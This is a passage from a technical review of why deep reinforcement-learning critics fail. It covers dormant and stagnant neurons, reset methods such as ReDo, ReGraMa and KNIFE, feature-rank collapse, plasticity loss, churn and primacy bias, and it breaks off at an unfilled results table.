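With a threshold of 0, ReDo leaves the network's output unchanged on the batch. Sokar and colleagues found that 0.1 worked better at high update-to-data ratios. A unit below the 0.1 threshold may still affect the output if it has a large outgoing weight, so resetting it can remove something useful.

"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested ReDo with DQN on 17 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million frames per game. Plain DQN's scores collapsed as the replay ratio (gradient updates per environment step) rose to 2, while DQN with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. Results were similar with three-step targets and with the Impala encoder. To rule out the total number of updates as the cause of the collapse, the paper also kept that total constant by shortening the runs as the ratio rose.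 DQN with ReDo then scored almost as well at a ratio of 1, with a quarter of the data, as it did at 0.25, whereas plain DQN got worse.

They also compared ReDo at a ratio of 1 with periodically resetting one of the last layers and with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. They tried several settings for each. ReDo outperformed both alternatives, which did about equally well, but they had tuned ReDo on five of the same 17 games.

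ReDo also helped DrQ(ε), a version of DQN that trains on slightly altered copies of each image to learn from less data. On Atari 100k, with ten runs per game, the benefit appeared at higher ratios. On four MuJoCo tasks with SAC, ReDo did not improve performance, but resets and weight decay lowered it in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suggested that SAC's networks were larger than these tasks required. They tested this on the Ant task by shrinking the actor and critic:

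| Width of SAC's layers | SAC | SAC with ReDo |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3,964 ± 953 | 4,472 ± 648 |
| Quarter | 2,016 ± 102 | 2,115 ± 212 |

The averages are higher with ReDo, but with five runs per setting and this much variation, the differences could be due to chance.

The choice of units to recycle mattered. Every 1,000 steps, Sokar and colleagues recycled a preset share of the units, which fell from 10 per cent to zero. Performance collapsed when they chose units at random or chose the most active ones. Choosing units by their estimated usefulness, a measure from an earlier method called continual backpropagation, worked about as well as using the dormancy score.

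Resetting only dormant units is not always best. *DrM* (2023), an agent that learns from images, also resets units that are not dormant. On three robot-arm tasks, it did much better than a version that used ReDo instead, possibly because the wider resets encouraged exploration.

### Wider layers do not reduce dormancy

Sokar and colleagues also doubled and quadrupled the width of all of DQN's layers at a ratio of 1. The percentage of dormant units stayed about the same, and scores improved slightly at most. With ReDo, scores appeared to keep improving as the network grew. Sokar and colleagues did not see the decline that Obando-Ceron and colleagues found, but Obando-Ceron's group had widened only the last hidden layer, by a factor of eight, and trained for 20 times as long.

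At a constant percentage, a wider network has more dormant units but also more working ones. The network with quadruple width had more working units than the default network had units, unless more than three quarters of the wider network's units were dormant. Yet it scored far below the default network with ReDo. A shortage of working units therefore can't be the main reason for DQN's poor scores at this ratio. ReDo may help because it keeps giving units fresh weights, which are easier to train.

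The effective rank is consistent with this. On *Demon Attack* after 10 million frames, it was 449 for DQN and 471 with ReDo, out of a maximum of 512. A unit that always outputs zero can't add to the rank, so at most 63 of DQN's 512 features, or 12 per cent, can have been completely inactive on the batch. Even without ReDo, DQN's last hidden layer was not close to a collapse.

### Where the activation score breaks down

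The dormancy score is based on the assumption that a unit with a small output contributes little and has stopped learning. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why this assumption fails in newer architectures.

Residual connections can make a dormancy score misleading if it is computed after the shortcut is added. If the shortcut carries a value of 5 and a dead unit inside the block adds 0, the sum is 5 and the unit looks active. If the shortcut carries 2 and a working unit adds −2, the sum is 0 and the unit looks dormant. ReDo can still help networks with residual connections, since it improved DQN with the Impala encoder, which has them.

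The dormancy score has a different problem with other activation functions, such as tanh, which limits outputs to between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 where the output is 0, so a unit there can learn easily. At an input of 3, the output is 0.995 and the slope is only about 0.01, so a unit there has almost stopped learning. The dormancy score is based on the size of the output, so it would give a higher score to the second unit.

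A unit can also stay active and keep learning but add little to what the network can represent. If a ReLU unit's input is positive for every state, the unit passes it on unchanged, like a linear unit. Lyle and colleagues call these zombie units. In an 18-layer residual network, the number of zombie units tracked later training difficulties more closely than the number of dead units in the last hidden layer. When they initialised a small network with only zombie units in its second layer, the loss did not fall in 2,000 updates. Gradients still pass through zombie units, so measuring gradients instead of activations would not necessarily find them.

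Liu and colleagues' remaining reason is normalisation, which makes each unit's output depend on the others. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, show that a unit with zero output can then still learn. Take two units with inputs of 3 and −4, and divide both by the length of the vector, which is 5. After the ReLU, the outputs are 0.6 and 0. Raising the negative input slightly shortens the vector, so the positive output increases, at a rate of

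3 × 4 / 5³ = 0.096

Without normalisation, this rate would be zero. With it, a gradient reaches the apparently dead unit through its active neighbour. This gradient is often small, but Adam rescales it and can produce a step large enough to reactivate the unit. In a simplified simulation with ordinary gradient descent, normalisation slowed the accumulation of dead units but did not stop it. With rescaled steps similar to Adam's, some units recovered and the number of dead units no longer rose continually.

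Normalised networks can still lose plasticity. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) attributes plasticity loss in plain supervised networks to unit inputs that drift downwards. But in a network with layer normalisation, blocking every proposed cause of this drift barely changed the loss of plasticity on one sequence of tasks (10.5 points without blocking and 10.7 with it).

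### Measuring gradients instead

Liu and colleagues propose GraMa, which keeps the form of the dormancy score but replaces activations with gradients:

GraMa score = (mean gradient magnitude at the unit) / (mean gradient magnitude over all units in the layer)

The training algorithm already computes these gradients, so the measure adds little work. ReGraMa resets low-scoring units in the same way as ReDo.

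In a plain ReLU network, a unit with a dormancy score of 0 also has a GraMa score of 0, provided the gradient is measured before the ReLU. This condition matters because a dead unit can have a large gradient at its output that never reaches its weights. A unit with a GraMa score of 0 can still have a dormancy score above 0. For example, a unit that ReDo has just reset may have a large activation, but its outgoing weights are zero, so its GraMa score is 0 until they change.

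Liu and colleagues compared the methods on BRO, an actor-critic agent whose networks combine residual connections with layer normalisation. On a task in which a simulated dog has to walk, ReDo reset many units that still had large gradients and missed many with small ones. Removing the units that GraMa selected also hurt performance less than removing those that ReDo selected. Scores on four tasks, relative to the agent without either method, were as follows:

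| Task | ReDo | ReGraMa |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 1.21 ± 0.03 |
| Humanoid run | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 1.16 ± 0.08 |
| Dog stand | 0.92 ± 0.12 | 1.12 ± 0.08 |
| Dog walk | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |

ReGraMa improved the average score by 14 per cent, and ReDo left it unchanged. Each result comes from only three runs. ReGraMa also resets the learned parameters of the normalisation layers. Liu and colleagues say this improved performance, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

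A further experiment increased the number of residual blocks from one to four in both the actor and the critic. ReGraMa continued to improve performance, while ReDo helped little and lowered the score at twice the original depth. Selecting the right units therefore seems to matter in deeper networks. But because the experiment changed both networks, it does not show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

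In a separate test of 1,000 units with low GraMa scores, none had a score above the threshold later in training. This fits the analysis of normalisation, in which a unit with zero output can recover only if some gradient still reaches it.

ReGraMa also outperformed ReDo on the Ant task when SAC used tanh or sigmoid activations. With tanh, however, the share of inactive units rose during training even under ReGraMa.

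### Silent and stagnant neurons

Two later measures change what counts as inactive. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a unit silent only if both its activation and its gradient are small. They use the gradient of the network's output instead of the gradient of the loss, which can vanish just because the current predictions are accurate. Their thresholds are 0.5 for the dormancy score and 0.05 for the gradient. Unit C in the first example, with a dormancy score of 0.48, would therefore be silent if its gradient were also small enough.

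He and Liu reset silent units in a PPO agent that chooses the quality of streamed video. Their measure of viewing quality improved by 178 per cent when the connection switched abruptly between fast and slow, but by only 1.6 per cent on recordings of real network conditions. PPO does not train a Q-function on replayed data, so these results are weak evidence about the critics in DQN or SAC.

*PRIME* (2026), which applies a similar measure to drones that provide emergency communications, notes that a dormant unit may still have a substantial gradient. But it measures the gradient after the activation function, so with ReLU the point applies to weak units but not to completely dead ones.

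Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, divide the length of each unit's gradient by the length of its incoming weight vector, then divide that ratio by the layer's average to get a score. A unit is stagnant if its score is below 0.25. Suppose a layer has two units, both with a gradient of length 0.1, but their incoming weight vectors have lengths of 1 and 100. Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.001, which average 0.0505, so their scores are 1.98 and 0.02. The second unit is stagnant because its weights are much larger, even though both gradients are the same length.

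One study examined teams of agents whose separate Q-functions feed into a mixing network, which estimates the value of the team's joint action. Stagnant units were most common in the mixing network and appeared even when the task stayed the same. ReDo and ReGraMa did not remove them effectively.

The proposed fix, KNIFE, replaces each stagnant unit with three others: a frozen copy that preserves what the old unit had learned, a new unit that can learn, and another frozen unit that cancels the new unit's initial output. On a series of changing StarCraft battles, KNIFE won more often than ReDo, ReGraMa and several other methods. The researchers also created stagnant units in a small game by altering the gradients without changing the network's outputs. The error in the learned values grew with the number of stagnant units they created.

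This is more direct evidence of harm than a correlation, but we would also expect this result from preventing units from learning. Whether naturally stagnant units learn as little depends on the optimiser. Adam, for example, rescales gradients, so it can turn a small gradient into a step of normal size.

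## Do low rank and dormant neurons cause the failure?

Falling rank and dormant units accompany many failures but may not cause them. For example, a learning rate that is too high could produce both the symptoms and the failure. Large steps can make ReLU units output zero for every input, which leaves them dormant and lowers the rank. They can also make the value estimates diverge, which ruins the policy. Rank and the agent's score would then fall together even if neither affected the other.

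If low rank itself caused the failure, agents with low-rank features should score badly regardless of what lowered the rank, and raising the rank should improve their scores. The same test applies to dormant neurons. To explain why larger critics fail, low rank or dormancy would also have to get worse as critics grow.

### Rank and score across many settings

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between rank and score in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, using the same 99 per cent measure of rank as Kumar and colleagues. They trained offline DQN agents on Atari and on bsuite, a set of small diagnostic problems such as balancing a pole. On DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, they used R2D2, a DQN variant with memory.

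A narrow set of Atari experiments used one algorithm, batches of 32 and a few learning rates. Runs with a higher final rank tended to score higher. A broader set added 12 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and 128 combinations of changes to the activation function, the dataset size, the loss and other settings. These runs lasted 20 million updates, ten times the usual length for this dataset. The link between rank and score disappeared and almost reversed in the broader set. Some agents with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best agents in the narrow set, and some with a high rank scored poorly.

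Pooling many kinds of runs can hide a link that holds within each kind. Gulcehre and colleagues checked for this by splitting the runs into subgroups and found no consistent trend that pooling had hidden.

In 256 configurations on *Asterix* and *Gravitar*, rank and score correlated strongly in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. ReLU agents above the median rank had normalised scores 0.09 higher on *Asterix* and 1.15 higher on *Gravitar* than those below it. With tanh, the differences were only 0.01 and 0.19. The ReLU differences do not measure the effect of rank alone, because nobody can set rank directly, and whatever raised it may also have raised the score.

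### Three phases of training

The rank of an offline DQN agent with ReLU units often falls twice. It drops abruptly in the first few updates, sometimes to a single digit. The agent scores poorly at this stage because it has learned only simple behaviour, but the drop does no lasting harm. The rank then slowly recovers and levels off while the agent learns to play well. If training continues for long enough, the rank may collapse again, often to 1, and the score often collapses with it.

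An agent with a low rank at the end of training may therefore still be in the first phase, if the learning rate was very low, or may already have reached the last, if it was very high. How many phases the agent goes through also depends on the data. On *Ice Hockey*, where most of the data came from near-random play, the agent never left the first phase, while on *Ms. Pac-Man* it went through all three.

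The late collapse also connects low rank with dormant neurons, because dead units limit the rank. Gulcehre and colleagues found many dead units in the last phase but few in the first, although the rank was low in both. At the end of training, rank and the number of dead units were strongly correlated. In a ReLU network trained for a very long time, low rank and dead units may both reflect the same damage.

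The case for rank is also strongest here. Gulcehre and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the highest rank or the fewest dead units, without testing the agents in the game. They then measured regret, which is how far the chosen agent fell short of the best one. After 2 million updates, regret was 0.24 when they chose by rank and 0.45 when they chose by dead units. After 20 million, it was 0.40 by rank and 0.25 by dead units. Both measures can be useful warnings, but which one works better depends on how long the agent has trained.

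### Raising the rank without raising the score

Raising the rank did not always improve performance. Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final rank by 67 on average but did not reliably improve the score. Another change added CURL, a loss term that trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image. With a weight of about 1, CURL prevented the rank from collapsing but made the agent play worse. With moderate weights, it changed neither rank nor score much. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that forcing the rank higher may stop a network from ignoring irrelevant details in the image.

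The clearest evidence that an agent's score can fall without a loss of rank comes from an experiment that started with a good critic. Gulcehre and colleagues trained an online DQN agent for 50 million frames and copied it. The original then stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. Under Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed level while its score collapsed. Under regression on Monte Carlo returns, its rank rose but its score still fell, though less than under Q-learning in most games. The same happened with behaviour value estimation, which, like offline SARSA, evaluates the policy that produced the data.

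Lowering the rank does not always hurt either. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty that makes a critic's singular values less even, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues' penalty does. It substantially raised a TD3 agent's return on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d and Ant, it also made the singular values less even but did not clearly raise the return. Since penalties in opposite directions have both improved some agents, a higher score after such a penalty is weak evidence about the effect of rank itself.

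### Bootstrapping is not enough to collapse the rank

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the rank collapsed only with bootstrapping, but SAC bootstrapped on the easier MuJoCo tasks without losing rank. The DeepMind Lab agents, which used an LSTM (a layer that carries information from one step to the next) with tanh activations, also kept their rank while bootstrapping. Their rank collapsed when Gulcehre and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, or the LSTM with an ordinary ReLU network.

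Feature rank can also collapse without bootstrapping. In behaviour cloning, a network learns by supervised learning to copy the actions in the dataset. At the default settings on Atari, its rank stayed much higher than DQN's, although DQN scored better. At high learning rates, however, the behaviour-cloned agents also developed dead units, lost rank and performed poorly. DQN's rank collapsed at lower learning rates, so value learning seems to make a network more vulnerable to rank collapse.

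Heavy reuse of the same data was another suspected cause. Gulcehre and colleagues tested this by training two networks, with different starting weights, on the same batches in the same order, but only one network chose the actions. The passive network ended with a lower rank and usually a far worse score, although both had reused the data equally. Only the active network could correct its errors by trying the actions it overrated.

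This suggests that errors about untried actions could lower the rank, rather than low rank causing the errors. Agents with larger value errors did have lower ranks on most of the Atari games, but this correlation doesn't show which caused the other. Gulcehre and colleagues also favour extrapolation to untried actions as the main reason for the last phase.

### Playing well with few live units

An agent can play well even when nearly all the units in a layer are dead. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained PPO agents whose image encoder kept its random starting weights, so only the later layers learned. The first of these layers had 64 units, and some agents reached expert play in *Pong* with as few as three of them active. When Norton switched off the active units, the score fell to −21, the worst possible, which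 shows that the agents' play depended on those few units.

Norton first treated the number of live units as a sign of a game's complexity, but found a simpler influence in a follow-up, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026). Most of a *Pong* screen is a bright background that never changes, so the layer's inputs are far from zero compared with how much they vary. Suppose a ReLU unit has one input that varies between 27 and 28, a weight of −0.1 and no bias. Its weighted input is always between −2.8 and −2.7, so the unit is dead. If we first subtract the average input of 27.5, the weighted input varies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the unit responds to about half of the inputs.

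Subtracting the average screen in *Pong* raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63. The agents trained this way reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none trained on the original screens did so within 50 million. But the extra units may not have caused the faster learning, because centred inputs can make learning easier in other ways.

In *Breakout*, the same change kept more units alive without clearly raising the average training score. Cutting the layer's learning rate by a factor of 49 also left more units alive there (36 to 46, compared with 9 to 26), but the agents scored lower. Norton notes that a smaller learning rate may slow learning by itself. These experiments used PPO and small networks, often with a single run per setting, so they are only indirect evidence about the critics in DQN or SAC. They still show that two agents can differ greatly in dormancy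 because of their inputs, without a matching difference in how well they learn.

Another test is to vary which units are repaired. Liu and colleagues, who proposed KNIFE, applied both KNIFE and ReDo to stagnant units and to dormant ones. On one StarCraft map, the win rate with KNIFE was 60.9 per cent when it treated stagnant units, 55.4 per cent when it treated dormant ones, and 46.1 per cent when it treated units that were not stagnant. With ReDo, the win rate was 55.2 per cent for stagnant units and 50.3 per cent for dormant ones.

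Liu and colleagues conclude that stagnant units are the main cause of the lost plasticity. Their results show that dormancy is not the best guide to which units need repair, but they don't establish what caused the decline, because a treatment can work best on certain units even if the cause lies elsewhere. Many dormant units may still be learning. In the first layer of the value network in *PRIME*, about 33 per cent of units were dormant, but only about 18 per cent had very small gradients.

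### Which symptom comes before divergence?

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared rank, dormancy and value growth within the same runs in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They trained SAC and TD3 agents 612 times on five MuJoCo tasks, with update-to-data ratios from 2 to 16. The actor and critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation, and each batch contained 2,048 transitions. An automatic check stopped a run and labelled it diverged if the critic's loss exceeded 100 million or its average estimate exceeded 1 million in magnitude.

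More than three quarters of the units in the HalfCheetah critics were dormant at every ratio, yet none of these runs diverged. Even at a ratio of 16, the estimates stayed in the hundreds and the returns were still rising after 60,000 steps. Having this many dormant units therefore did not stop the critics from learning.

On Walker2d and Ant at a ratio of 4, some runs diverged within 80,000 steps and others did not, although only their random seeds differed. Bu and colleagues tested which measurements at step 15,000 could predict the outcome. They scored each measurement by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a run that later diverged above one that did not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

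| Measurement at step 15,000 | AUC on Walker2d | AUC on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Early growth is how fast the logarithm of the average estimate rose over the preceding 10,000 steps. The estimates were still far below the danger level then. On Walker2d, the estimates in runs that later diverged typically grew another 120-fold before the check stopped those runs. The scores for dormancy are below 0.5 mainly because of how the prediction model was fitted. Without that fitting step, they are 0.53 and 0.43, which is about chance.

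The rank predicted divergence about as well as value growth did, so these results count against dormancy much more than against rank. As on Atari, the early drop in rank was harmless, and only the later drop was a warning sign. In the HalfCheetah runs at a ratio of 16, the rank (by the entropy measure) typically dropped from about 415 before training to 120 at the first measurement after learning began, then fell by only about 5 per cent. In Ant at a ratio of 4, it fell by a further 90 per cent after that first measurement.

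If the later fall in rank caused the values to diverge, it should begin before they do. Bu and colleagues recorded 24 diverging runs in finer detail. In all 24, the values began to climb unusually fast, typically about 6,300 steps before the run was stopped. The rank changed unusually in only 14, typically about 500 steps after the values began to climb. That lag is too short and uncertain to establish which came first, but the other ten runs suggest that values can diverge without an unusual change in rank.

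Divergence also did not mean a low score in these short runs. On Walker2d, the runs that diverged had a slightly higher median best return than the others (486 compared with 424), and no Ant run at a ratio of 4 had a positive return. The predictions therefore concern the critic's stability, not the agent's performance. Divergence may lower returns later in training, but the evidence comes from only a few longer runs. Of four HalfCheetah runs that continued to 200,000 steps, three kept their estimates at or below about 300 and finished at or near their best returns. In the fourth, the estimates passed 6,000 and the return fell from 932 to −355.

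### What resets and layer normalisation changed

The HalfCheetah critics could learn with most of their units dormant, but they learned more when restarted. In one set of runs at a ratio of 16, Bu and colleagues restarted both critics whenever more than 10 per cent of the units were dormant, but at most once every 8,000 steps. The dormant share was always above 10 per cent, so the restarts happened at regular intervals. At 60,000 steps, the median return was 1,229 with restarts and 506 without, and the restarted agent was ahead in all six pairs of runs.

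The advantage was smaller over the whole period from 20,000 to 60,000 steps (376 compared with 282), because the return dropped after each restart. The gain shows that the old critics were not learning as well as they could, but it doesn't show that dormant units were the cause, because a restart also replaces every other weight and clears the optimiser's averages.

Layer normalisation removed all the symptoms. On Walker2d at a ratio of 4, Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of agents, each pair with one agent that had layer normalisation in its critic and one that didn't. None of the critics with normalisation diverged, compared with 17 of the 32 without it. The median share of dormant units fell from 83 per cent to zero, and the rank barely declined after learning began. However, in the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it.

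A critic can therefore have a high rank, active units and stable values and still produce a worse policy. These runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so the normalised critics might have caught up with more training. Normalisation changed rank, dormancy and value growth together, so this experiment doesn't show which of them caused the divergence.

### Do these problems get worse with size?

Bu and colleagues also trained agents of the usual size on Walker2d, with layers of 256 units and batches of 256, at a ratio of 16. None of the 24 runs diverged in 40,000 steps, whereas all ten runs with layers of 2,048 units and batches of 2,048 diverged within 30,000. Size appears to have a strong effect, but the comparison does not isolate the critic because the actor and the batch grew with it.

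Gulcehre and colleagues compared networks with 2, 8 and 16 layers on three small bsuite tasks. The rank became very low at every depth, and the deeper networks did worse than the two-layer ones. Agents performed poorly when the rank reached 1, by which point all the ReLU units had died. A complete collapse clearly makes the critic useless, because a critic whose features are all zero gives every state the same value. But a fall in rank from 400 to 100 need not do proportionate damage.

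In supervised learning, larger networks can lose more rank and still generalise better. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derived a limit on the gap between a network's test loss and its training loss. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

gap ≤ √( (1/n) · Σ (width of layer + width of previous layer) · d )

Here n is the number of training examples, the sum runs over the layers, and d is the effective dimension of the features entering each layer. Because d is a smoothed count of the directions in use, it differs from the 99 per cent measure. If two neighbouring layers each grow from 512 to 2,048 units, their combined width quadruples, so their term in the sum shrinks only if d falls below a quarter of its old value.

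Li and Xu found in experiments that the limit often shrank as networks grew, because the features became so much more compressed. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, most layers ended with an effective rank close to zero. Training also reduced the rank of the features.

Low rank is therefore not a sign of failure in itself, even in a large network. The network may have discarded details that do not help predict the labels. A classifier with fixed labels will not need those details again, but a critic may need them when its targets change. The supervised results do not rule out that low rank harms a critic, but they do mean that low rank alone is not enough evidence that a large critic is damaged.

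### Low-rank updates are different from low-rank features

Rank can also describe a network's weights. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots, measures the rank of the actor's weight matrices and features separately, and notes that the features can collapse even when the weights have a high rank. For example, a ReLU layer's weight matrix could be the identity, which has full rank. If every bias is −10 and no input exceeds 10, every output is zero, so the features have rank 0.

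This distinction matters for the low-rank critic that Zhuang and colleagues tested on larger problems after their 15-state chain. As before, they trained only a low-rank addition to frozen random weights W₀, this time in the critic's residual blocks:

W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has a low rank. In one critic, W₀ had rank 1,024 and BA had rank at most 96. Adding BA to W₀ could lower the rank by at most 96, so W always had rank at least 928. The method restricts how the weights can change, but it does not force the features to have a low rank.

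On seven hard DeepMind Control tasks, with five runs per task, the average returns were as follows. SimbaV2 and BRC are residual designs for large critics:

| Critic | All weights trained | Low-rank updates |
|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2, 512 units wide, 2 blocks | 701 | 701 |
| SimbaV2, 1,024 units wide, 4 blocks | 720 | 777 |
| BRC, 4,096 units wide, 2 blocks | 625 | 755 |

On average, the restriction made no difference for the smallest critic but helped both larger ones. In the larger SimbaV2 critic, only about 5 million parameters could change, compared with 35 million in ordinary training. Training all the weights for the first quarter or half of the run before switching to low-rank updates was not reliably better than using low-rank updates from the start. Zhuang and colleagues think the restriction keeps the critic from fitting to errors in its targets and quirks of the replay buffer.

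They also removed W₀, so that each affected weight matrix had a low rank. The smaller SimbaV2 critic then performed much worse, while the larger one's performance dropped less. Even without W₀, the shortcuts around each block can carry features past the low-rank matrices, so the features may keep a higher rank. The results support limiting how a large critic's weights can change, but they don't support aiming for low-rank features.

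## Moving targets, resets and classification losses

A critic's targets keep changing during training. The correct values change whenever the agent improves its policy, and bootstrapping changes the targets even when the policy stays the same. If fitting each set of targets leaves the network slightly worse at fitting the next, the damage can build up over millions of updates. Low-rank features and dormant neurons could then be signs of a wider loss of plasticity.

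### Fitting one set of targets after another

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this decline directly. They gave a partly trained network a new function f to learn and a fixed number of updates, then recorded the remaining error:

remaining error = average of ( g(x) − f(x) )²

Here g is the network after the updates, and the average covers many inputs x and many new functions f. If this error rises as training continues, the network has lost capacity. This loss can't be detected from the network's current outputs. For example, a network whose final-layer weights are all zero and one whose ReLU units are all dead both output zero, but the one with dead units has much more trouble learning something new.

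In one experiment, networks learned 30 random functions in a row on the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks fitted the later functions less well, while networks with around a million parameters fitted them better because what they had learned from earlier functions helped. Capacity loss was therefore worst in the smallest networks, but it would have to be worst in large ones to explain why large critics fail. However, the targets in this experiment were not bootstrapped and the images never changed.

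The same test on agents gave a milder result. Lyle and colleagues saved copies of DQN and Rainbow networks at several points during Atari training, then trained each copy to fit random functions for 50,000 steps. In most games, copies saved later in training fit the functions modestly worse.

They also proposed InFeR, a remedy that attaches ten extra outputs to the features and trains them to stay at 100 times their initial values. This preserves some of the network's original flexibility. InFeR improved Rainbow overall on 57 Atari games, with large gains on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, but it slowed learning on *Asteroids* and *James Bond*. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced and sometimes reversed these slowdowns, so extra width helped when part of the network was used to preserve old outputs.

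Sudden changes of task do more damage. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN and Rainbow can lose the ability to learn across a series of tasks, with only a tiny fraction of their units still active. But *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss matters less when tasks change gradually. Experiments with abrupt changes may therefore exaggerate the problem for a critic whose target network changes slowly.

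### Large values can hide small differences

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested weight size, feature rank and the number of dead units as causes of plasticity loss, and mostly found that they did not explain it. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues argued that no single quantity explains every case. Besides the dead and zombie units described earlier, they identified the size of the targets as a cause specific to regression.

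They illustrated it with a simple task. A DQN agent sees an image and gets a reward of 1 if its action matches the image's label. The next image is random, so the action doesn't affect later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a perfect agent's future rewards are worth 99 after any action, so the correct action is worth 100 and every other action 99. The critic has to learn this difference of 1 on top of a value shared by all actions, which climbs from 0 to 99 during training.

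Lyle and colleagues trained networks on fixed random targets plus a constant to separate the effect of the targets' size from that of their movement. Networks trained with larger constants were worse at fitting new targets later, even when the new targets averaged zero. Layer normalisation reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The networks seemed to represent the constant along one direction of their features, which became much larger than the others. As in the four-feature example, this can lower the effective rank even though no other direction has shrunk. An agent that learns to collect more reward has larger values to represent, so its critic could lose rank partly because its policy is improving. This would help to explain why rank doesn't reliably predict the score.

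Weights can also grow too large. When Lyle and colleagues trained networks for 15 million updates on images with repeatedly reshuffled labels, the weights grew in every architecture that lost plasticity. Combining weight decay with layer normalisation prevented most of the plasticity loss in supervised tests. But weight decay interfered with learning on Atari, so a remedy for plasticity loss can make the agent perform worse overall.

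### Churn and flat directions

These causes had similar effects on the neural tangent kernel. In networks that had lost plasticity, the gradients for many inputs pointed in similar directions, so an update for one input also changed the outputs for many others.

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, studied these unintended changes. Churn is the change in the network's output for an input x that was not in the training batch:

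churn at x = output after the update − output before it ≈ g(x) · (change in weights)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output at x. In the two-weight example, an update for the current pair raised the estimate at the next state from 10 to 10.29, a churn of 0.29. Tang and colleagues found that the kernel loses rank over a series of tasks, which makes the gradients more alike and increases churn.

C-CHAIN reduces churn by adding a loss term that discourages changes to the network's outputs for a separate batch of data. It improved learning across 24 environments with changing tasks and beat related methods in most of them. The earlier study *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) described how churn in the values and churn in the policy can reinforce each other. Since reducing churn improves performance, churn probably harms learning. But C-CHAIN also changes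 the size of the updates, which may account for some of its benefit.

Plasticity loss also appears in the curvature of the loss function. This curvature is measured by the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. An eigenvalue near zero corresponds to a direction in which the loss has almost no curvature. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) found that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues had fallen close to zero before networks failed to learn a new task.

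A linearised network shows why this matters. Under gradient descent on a squared error, the part of the error along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue λ shrinks independently of the rest:

error after K updates = (1 − ηλ)^K × initial error

After 1,000 updates with a learning rate η of 0.01, almost nothing remains of an error along a direction with λ = 1, but about 90 per cent remains along a direction with λ = 0.01. An error shrinks to a thousandth of its size in this time only if λ is at least about 0.69. If too few directions meet this threshold, the network can't learn a typical new task in the time available, even though its weights could represent the solution.

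Prakash and colleagues tested a remedy, L2-ER, that penalises large weights and rewards a high effective rank in the layers' inputs. It preserved plasticity on three series of image tasks and on a simulated ant task in which the floor's friction kept changing. Penalising the weights alone worked on most of these four, but rewarding rank alone worked on none. This is further evidence against low feature rank being the main fault.

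The ant task was the only reinforcement-learning test. Prakash and colleagues leave the theory of changing policies and values to future work, and they say their evidence that the collapse causes plasticity loss is empirical. In the linear model, the target also stays fixed during each task, but a bootstrapped critic never has a fixed target.

### Too much training on early data

An agent that reuses its data heavily trains for a long time on whatever it collected first. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued that agents overfit this early experience and then fail to learn from later data. In an extreme test on a task in which a four-legged robot runs, they let SAC collect 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

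The agent could have failed because it collected poor data or because it could no longer learn from good data. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues trained another SAC agent with nine updates per step. It performed badly, so they gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent with the same settings. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent's data were therefore good enough, and the problem was in its networks.

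This test does not show that the fault was overfitting. When Hussing and colleagues later trained SAC for too long on early data, the critic's value estimates diverged and no longer fitted even those data. Nikishin and colleagues also saw estimates diverge in an agent that failed to make a simulated walker stand, and these had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. "Primacy bias" is therefore best understood as lasting damage from early training, which can take several forms.

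### Resetting the network

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to re-initialise some or all of the layers at regular intervals but keep the replay buffer. They tested it on SAC and two other agents. SPR builds on Rainbow and also learns to predict its own future features, and DrQ is an actor-critic agent that learns from images. The scores are interquartile means, with 20 runs per Atari game and 10 per control task:

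| Agent | Test bed | Layers reset | Interval in steps | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
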